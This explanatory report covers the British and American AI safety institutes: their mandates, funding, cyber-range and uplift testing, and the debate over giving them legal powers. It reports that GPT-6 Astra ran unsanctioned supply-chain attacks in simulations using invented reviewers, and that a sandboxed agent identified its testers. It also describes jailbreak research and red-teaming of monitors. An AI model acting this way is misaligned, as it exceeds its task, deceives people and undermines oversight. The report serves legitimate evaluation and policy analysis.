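# National AI safety institutes: what they test, what powers they should have and how they work together

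## What a national AI safety institute is and how the first ones arose

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries have followed. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Both test models from leading AI companies, but neither can order a company to do anything.

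These bodies work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most such models are closed, meaning that developers run them on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), so anyone can download, copy and alter them, and the developer cannot undo the release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models from only four to seven months earlier.

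Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix faults or hold the model back. It includes testing safeguards, which are measures to stop a released model from helping with harmful acts, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Testers do this by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. In February 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The technique works against the best-defended systems.

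### Four jobs

A government can give an institute four separate jobs. The first is analysis, in which staff read the research, consult experts and work out what could go wrong. The second is testing, in which staff run the models and measure what they can do. The third is advising ministers on what the findings mean for policy. The fourth is compulsion, which means using legal power to make a company hand over a model, correct a fault or stop a release. Much of the disagreement over institutes is about which of these jobs the same body should do.

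The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It also ruled out certifying any system as safe, because evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a model can do.

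The UK institute can therefore only report a bad test result, which does not oblige anyone to act. The company may act on it, and ministers may act under whatever other laws they have.

The UK government gave two reasons for a government to test models, even if the tester cannot act on what it finds. The first was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. The second was that some questions touch on national security, and only a government holds the secret knowledge needed to test them properly. A company can ask a model about weapons, but its staff may not know which answers would really help someone build one. The second reason seems the stronger argument against leaving testing to private firms, though it applies to only part of what institutes test.

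### What testing requires

A small team with a library can do analysis, but testing needs access to models, computing power, secure facilities and technical staff, which account for most of an institute's cost.

Access is simplest for open-weight models, which any institute can download. For an unreleased closed model, an institute without legal powers needs the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute has such access to leading models, and it says its close collaborations with AI companies also give it some insight into how they develop their systems.

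A test with too little computing power can make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute, working with the AI security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks. A token is a short piece of text, and the budget limits how much a model may read and write. The institute later raised the usual caps on computing power for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents solved harder tasks, and the estimate of how fast the frontier was moving also changed. An institute without enough computing power for long tests may therefore mislead ministers about how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

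Secure facilities are meant to isolate the model under test from the outside world, which has proved difficult. In April 2026, staff at the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on their research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute has since rebuilt parts of its test environment, but it reported in October that some of the security work was unfinished.

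The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. It now has more than 100, along with £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, according to the AI Security Institute itself. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for the centre's initial budget in March 2024. The comparison slightly overstates the difference in capacity, since the US centre can draw on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security for help with evaluations, but $10 million still doesn't pay for many long test runs or many people who know how to design them.

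### The taskforce, the summit and the American institute

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates to April 2023. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, then launched it as a permanent institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Security Institute attributes the decision to the need for technical expertise about AI "in the heart of government".

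Its first mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government set four priorities for its early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that also serve attackers, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of safeguards and of the security around a model
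- loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction

By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit and placed it inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. This institute also relied on voluntary cooperation, and ABC News reports that under President Biden the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November, and a second, of OpenAI's o1, in December. Within about a year of the summit, both governments had moved from analysis to testing without needing a new law.

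### What the renamings changed

Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in early 2025. Most accounts date this to February, though the OECD gives January. The change is better described as a shift of emphasis than as a broader mandate. The OECD says the mandate grew to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses, but in the founding paper ministers had already put security in scope and listed cybercrime among the first things to test. Bias and discrimination were among the priorities in 2023, but the AI Security Institute does not include them in the examples it now gives of its research areas, which range from cyber misuse and safeguards to human influence and the control of misaligned systems. Work on society continued under the new name, and in September 2025 the institute published a large study of people who use chatbots for political information.

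The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks, but none of this has given it additional power over companies.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector moved with it. The move puts the testers closer to the people they advise, but also in the department responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, where their findings could one day be unwelcome.

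The United States renamed its institute in June 2025 with a sharper political message. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported on a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped the word. Lutnick announced it on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long.

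The tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre were less of a break with the past than the speech was. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to check foreign models for security holes, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The department did not mention loss of control, one of the four British priorities, by name. It also told CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that falls outside all four jobs described above. The British founding paper also promoted AI to some extent, since ministers hoped that safer AI would be adopted faster, but they did not ask the institute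 to lobby.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The later record partly supports both views. The centre continued testing, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with the UK institute. But the model evaluations NIST lists since the change are of Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and several from DeepSeek, whereas the two joint evaluations of 2024 were of American models.

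The American centre took its third name in autumn 2026, but its stated tasks barely changed. In an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the legal definition stayed the same, so an "SI system" in an American document is simply an AI system and need not surpass people. The centre was using its new name by 12 October. Its tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

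The larger American changes of 2026 happened outside the centre's written mandate. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that Lutnick had months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader then, and the Associated Press wrote that it had stopped publishing its research.

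That last point needs some qualification. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports of an order to stop publishing test findings, but the joint assessment with the UK came out the following month. On 24 November the centre released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. The draft gives guidance on measuring how much a model improves what people can do. However, to judge a company's claims, outsiders would need results on named models, not just guidance on method.

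### The two mandates compared, and the bodies that followed

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, from a taskforce begun in April 2023 | Announced November 2023 |
| Present name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Host | Cabinet Office, previously DSIT | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Tests models itself | Yes, before and after release | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
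| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million |

Both bodies exist because ministers or officials decided to create them, and the American case shows how easily a later government can rename or redirect such a body. Some members of Congress want to give the American centre a basis in statute. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would also change the centre's name again.

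The British institute served as the model for others. The OECD names Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries with equivalent bodies, which cooperate through an international network. The UK's AI Security Institute has also agreed with an Australian institute to share research findings and work on good practice in evaluation. Its partners vary in type. Its first collaboration with France, in February 2024, was with Inria, the national research institute for digital science. Unlike the British and American bodies, the European Union's AI Office enforces legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which is the difference that matters most for the argument over powers.

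## How institutes test models, from question sets to simulated attacks

Institutes' tests differ mainly in how closely they resemble the harm that worries governments. A model can answer a question about computer security in seconds and a program can mark the answer, but answering well is very different from breaking into a real company's network. Attacking a simulated company network is much more realistic, but the UK institute (AISI) spent five months on its latest one. An institute can produce hundreds of questions and dozens of practical tasks, but only a handful of simulated networks.

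Much of the public detail about these methods comes from the UK. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of test results. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Many of the detailed figures the institute has published since then concern cyberattacks.

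### Question sets

The quickest way to assess a model is to ask it hundreds of questions and automatically calculate the share it answers correctly. Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key, but written answers need a marker. Testers often use a second language model as the marker, and it makes mistakes too. In 2025 the AI Security Institute published a statistical framework for checking how reliable these automatic markers are.

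Running a question set costs little. The institute has also released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Most of the expense probably comes from writing the questions, which experts have to draft and check.

A question set measures what a model knows. If the questions are well chosen, a poor score is some evidence that the model would be of little use to an attacker. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model would be useful to one, because a model that can describe an attack may still be unable to carry it out. Institutes therefore also give models practical tasks.

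### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, usually a command line on a sealed-off computer, and has to work out the steps itself. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. AISI's cyber tasks include capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise among security professionals. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the model produced the flag.

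AISI has 96 of these narrow cyber tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute sorted the 70 by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone technical with little security background
- 25 for an apprentice with about one to three years in the field
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
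- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is its average success rate. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time, with a larger budget of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

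These tests are still cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

The institute also uses these results to calculate a measure of progress called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

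In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. This revision roughly doubled the expected growth over a year, from a factor of about 2.8 to 5.9. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

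Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both British trends, and the measure began to fail. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A horizon is the point where a model starts to fail, so testers can't locate it for a model that hardly fails. The institute keeps the low token limit partly for this reason, although it admits that the limit understates what the models can do.

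Agent tasks also cover abilities other than hacking. For its trends report, AISI grouped its autonomy tasks into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication (a model copying itself from computer to computer) and the basic skills needed for either. In October 2026 it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

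### A cyber range, step by step

Even expert-level challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where they can watch a model attempt the whole chain. In April 2026, for example, AISI tested Mythos Preview on its best-known range, The Last Ones.

The range represents a small corporate network with four subnets, or separate sections, and about 20 machines. Its designers planted weaknesses in sequence, so that exploiting one lets the attacker reach the next. The full attack has 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

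The test begins after an attacker has gained access to the network. The testers explicitly tell the model to attack, and it works alone, choosing its own commands and reading the results. It can use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit for a narrow task. The testers record how many of the 32 steps it has completed as it uses those tokens. They gave Mythos Preview ten attempts.

AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, making it the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average can be used to compare models that never finish. Mythos Preview's results were uneven. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

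Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts would narrow that range, and the price of model use is hardly an obstacle because a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85. The 100-million-token limit held the score down. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

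The network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. That conclusion seems to fit the evidence, and it is still serious because many organisations run networks like that.

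GPT-5.5 later matched the result, finishing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower represents a site with operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems. Both checkpoints carried the same product name. A pre-deployment result therefore applies to the version the institute tested, and the developer may release a stronger one.

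### A network with no planted weakness

By April the institute expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, so it built harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security.

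*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range with three separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors machines for malicious activity. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker to find.

The models started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no account on its Windows systems. Their goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research part of the network, which would let them control the Windows machines there. The testers told them only the goal.

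OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

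| Model | Range | Runs in which the model finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
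| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions. Zorz lists others. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

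The router mistake probably weakens the result most, because it removed a stage the designers had meant to be difficult. It is less likely to explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and never succeeded. Other conditions worked against the models, and the institute noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

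Like other leading developers, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, measured levels of ability at which extra duties or restrictions apply. It rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, a level that calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. AISI said its results supported the rating. Checking a developer's judgement of its own model in this way is one of the reasons the British government gave for having a public tester.

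Testing at this level takes time, and an institute may have little of it before a release. Constantin reports that the institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Twelve runs of 15 hours each would take more than a week if done one after another, so the institute must have run many of them at the same time. GPT-6 Astra's runs typically took nearly two days each. As ranges get harder and runs get longer, a few days of access may no longer be enough.

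Observers disagree about how well success on a cyber range predicts real-world danger. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, recorded one sceptical argument, which is that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against treating benchmarks as forecasts. However, institutes test models with some safeguards off, while the public uses them with safeguards on, so the safeguards may partly explain the absence of a catastrophe. The NCSC took the Zero Energy results seriously. On the day they came out, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

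Testers can make tests more realistic still by using real products. In FrontierCyber, a test suite from the private company Irregular, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy challenges (63% against 14%), medium ones (30% against 15%) and hard ones (39% against 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult.

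### Uplift studies

In a cyber range the model works alone, but governments also worry about people who use a model as an assistant. The Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An uplift study measures this help by testing how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

The design resembles a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The control group does the task with ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and the other group has the model as well. Both groups get the same instructions and time, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Researchers might measure the share of people who succeed, the quality of their work or the time they take. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' average results.

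Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this size the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from about a 2-point decrease to a 22-point increase. To halve the margin, the researchers would need four times as many people, each of whom may have to work for hours or days under supervision. This is the main reason uplift studies cost so much more than question sets.

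Three design choices can change the result. The first is who takes part, since a model may help novices a great deal and experts hardly at all, or the reverse. The second is what the control group may use. A new model will look more dangerous if that group has only a search engine than if it has last year's model. The third is the task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, and the reliability of their conclusion depends on how closely the two tasks match.

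Two teams can therefore study the same model and report very different figures without either making a mistake. Shared guidance would make their studies easier to compare. The American centre's draft guidance on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is a step towards this, though it could still change because NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

Institutes can use the same approach to measure benefits as well as harms. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described a pilot study of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks, which it ran with the government's Future of Work Unit. It has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

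A study that needs several months to recruit participants, test them and grade their work will often describe a model that its developer has already replaced. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The result can still be useful as a lower limit on how much newer models help people, if those models are at least as helpful, but it usually comes too late to affect the release of the model studied.

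### Red-teaming safeguards

Institutes often switch safeguards off when they measure what a model can do. They then need to test separately how well the safeguards hold up, because the public uses the model with them on.

One useful measure is expert effort, the hours that skilled people need to find a way past the safeguards. Few safeguards stop everyone, but one that takes a specialist team several weeks to defeat will put off most attackers, while one that an amateur can defeat in ten minutes gives little protection. The measure also depends on what the team finds, because a trick that works on one request is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, which works on many.

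A measure that takes fewer resources is the share of a fixed set of attacks that the model refuses. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards have to stop criminals from using it to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to run whole attacks on well-defended targets. Even a high refusal rate cannot show that they do, because real attackers change their approach until something works.

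Measuring the effort an expert needs to break a model's safeguards takes such attackers into account, but automation complicates this measure. Once someone has built a tool like AISI's automated jailbreaking technique, the next attacker may need far less skill, so the first expert's hours no longer measure the remaining protection.

Other safeguards protect against the model itself. Developers use systems called monitors to watch what AI agents do inside the company and flag suspicious behaviour. By July 2026 an AI Security Institute team was red-teaming the internal monitors of frontier companies. Outsiders could not test these monitors without the companies' cooperation, because they run on private systems.

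Safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker, because anyone who has the parameters can alter them. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not last after fine-tuning, further training that a user can do after downloading a model.

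### Simulations of a model's own conduct

Tests of conduct measure what a model does without being asked, whereas the methods described so far measure what it can do, or help a person do, on request. Unprompted behaviour became an urgent concern for AISI in 2026, after AI agents at several organisations, including AISI, took unauthorised action against real targets during cyber tests.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute tested whether the model would behave in the same way. It used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate everything the model deals with, including computers, websites and people, so nothing it did could reach a real system. The testers also turned off the classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block cyber misuse, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)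 describes this design.

In each simulation, the testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They then looked for supply-chain attacks on simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the task. In such an attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of tests.

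*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical attack, in which the model chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes the model sent harmless contributions first, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs it disputed accurate security reviews.

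The institute also tested whether clearer instructions would prevent attacks. In the 10 scenarios most likely to produce an attack, it told the model more plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so clearer instructions prevented most of them, but a developer could not rely on instructions alone.

The model often asked for permission before it attacked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as consent, even after noting that no human had written it. The 29.2% rate might have been lower if a person had been there to say no. But companies increasingly leave agents to work unsupervised for hours, and an automatic reply is quite realistic in that setting.

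Rates like these depend heavily on the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's overall attack rate was 29.2%, but on the 10 scenarios most likely to produce an attack it was 52% before the testers clarified the instructions. Customers can't infer from either figure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Comparisons between models are more informative. On the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked more than four times as often as its predecessor.

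OpenAI, by contrast, reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings. The British and OpenAI results can both be true, because a model may behave better across a wide range of work and worse in one kind of situation, and the British simulations concentrated on a situation that had already caused real incidents. If that explains the difference, it is an argument for outside testing, since a developer's average can hide a problem that a narrower test finds.

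Simulations of this kind need no purpose-built network, so they are cheaper than a cyber range and testers can run many of them. They are also easier for a model to recognise as simulations. The institute's main caveat was that GPT-6 Astra may have done so and acted differently as a result.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Institutes can also use all these methods on open-weight models to see how soon an ability found in a closed model becomes available to everyone. To measure the lag, AISI finds the closed model that performs most like a given open-weight model and counts the months between their releases.

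GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

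CAISI, the American centre, reached a similar answer by comparing overall capabilities instead of cyber skills alone. It placed GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of about six months.

Open-weight models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on The Last Ones, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

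Because of the lag, an institute that tests a closed model before release gets an early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the gap of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027, without enforceable safeguards. This estimate only adds the gap to the release date and could easily be wrong. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

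The warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Companies can repair their systems in those months, and AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In November 2026, however, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had already risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that the attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses.

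Testing before release matters even more when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. An institute needs access beforehand to influence such a release, but neither the British nor the American institute can demand it.

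## The case for a scientific adviser that tests by agreement

British ministers have repeatedly defended the UK institute's lack of legal power, and they credit the voluntary approach with getting it access to unreleased models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the institute's role is to "build an evidence base" on AI risks for government decisions. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, in her written answer on the AI Security Institute, said it was committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks, and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

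### Why ministers prefer expertise to powers

A regulator could use any fault a developer shows it to fine the developer or block a release, so the developer's lawyers will probably advise it to answer only the questions asked. The developer risks much less by showing the same fault to an adviser, which may also help fix it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with some safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet, as its *Incident Report* explains, and companies have let it attack their private monitoring systems. Parliament would struggle to give the institute a legal right to all this, because it would have to know in advance what access to require.

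An adviser can also change its tests quickly, whereas a test with legal consequences has to stay the same long enough for companies to prepare for it and for courts to review it. The UK institute can drop a test as soon as it stops being informative, and it was already building harder cyber ranges when models began to finish The Last Ones.

The hiring argument is weaker. The institute competes for staff with the companies it tests, and a researcher who wants to run experiments may prefer a laboratory to an inspectorate. But a regulator can run a laboratory too, and pay probably matters more to most recruits than the employer's legal status.

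Narayan gave the fullest defence of testing by agreement on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory to depend on the goodwill of the Americans. Narayan replied that what mattered was making Britain about the best place in the world to assess models before release. He knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had pre-deployment access because of a statute. He said Britain was also the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had achieved this through "state capacity", meaning a public body good enough that companies want to work with it. He did not rule out legislation, but wanted anyone proposing a change to show that it would do better.

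If Narayan is right about other countries, nobody has yet compared the two approaches. Companies may well tell a regulator less, but the British experience cannot show this because Britain has tried only one approach.

Maynard also pointed out that the institute could not stop a release. Narayan agreed, and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either. He concluded that because the country could not contain the risks, it had to understand them and strengthen its defences. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a power to block releases, but a weak one against a power to demand access, which would still be useful to a government that had given up on blocking releases.

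In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. But the inspectors of 1833 could enter mills and punish their owners, so the example fits the voluntary model rather badly. It is a better argument for giving experts powers than for expertise alone, and Narayan also promised in the speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

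### How voluntary access works

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. The memoranda are statements of intent with no legal force, and they cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services. A developer still decides what to share for each model and when.

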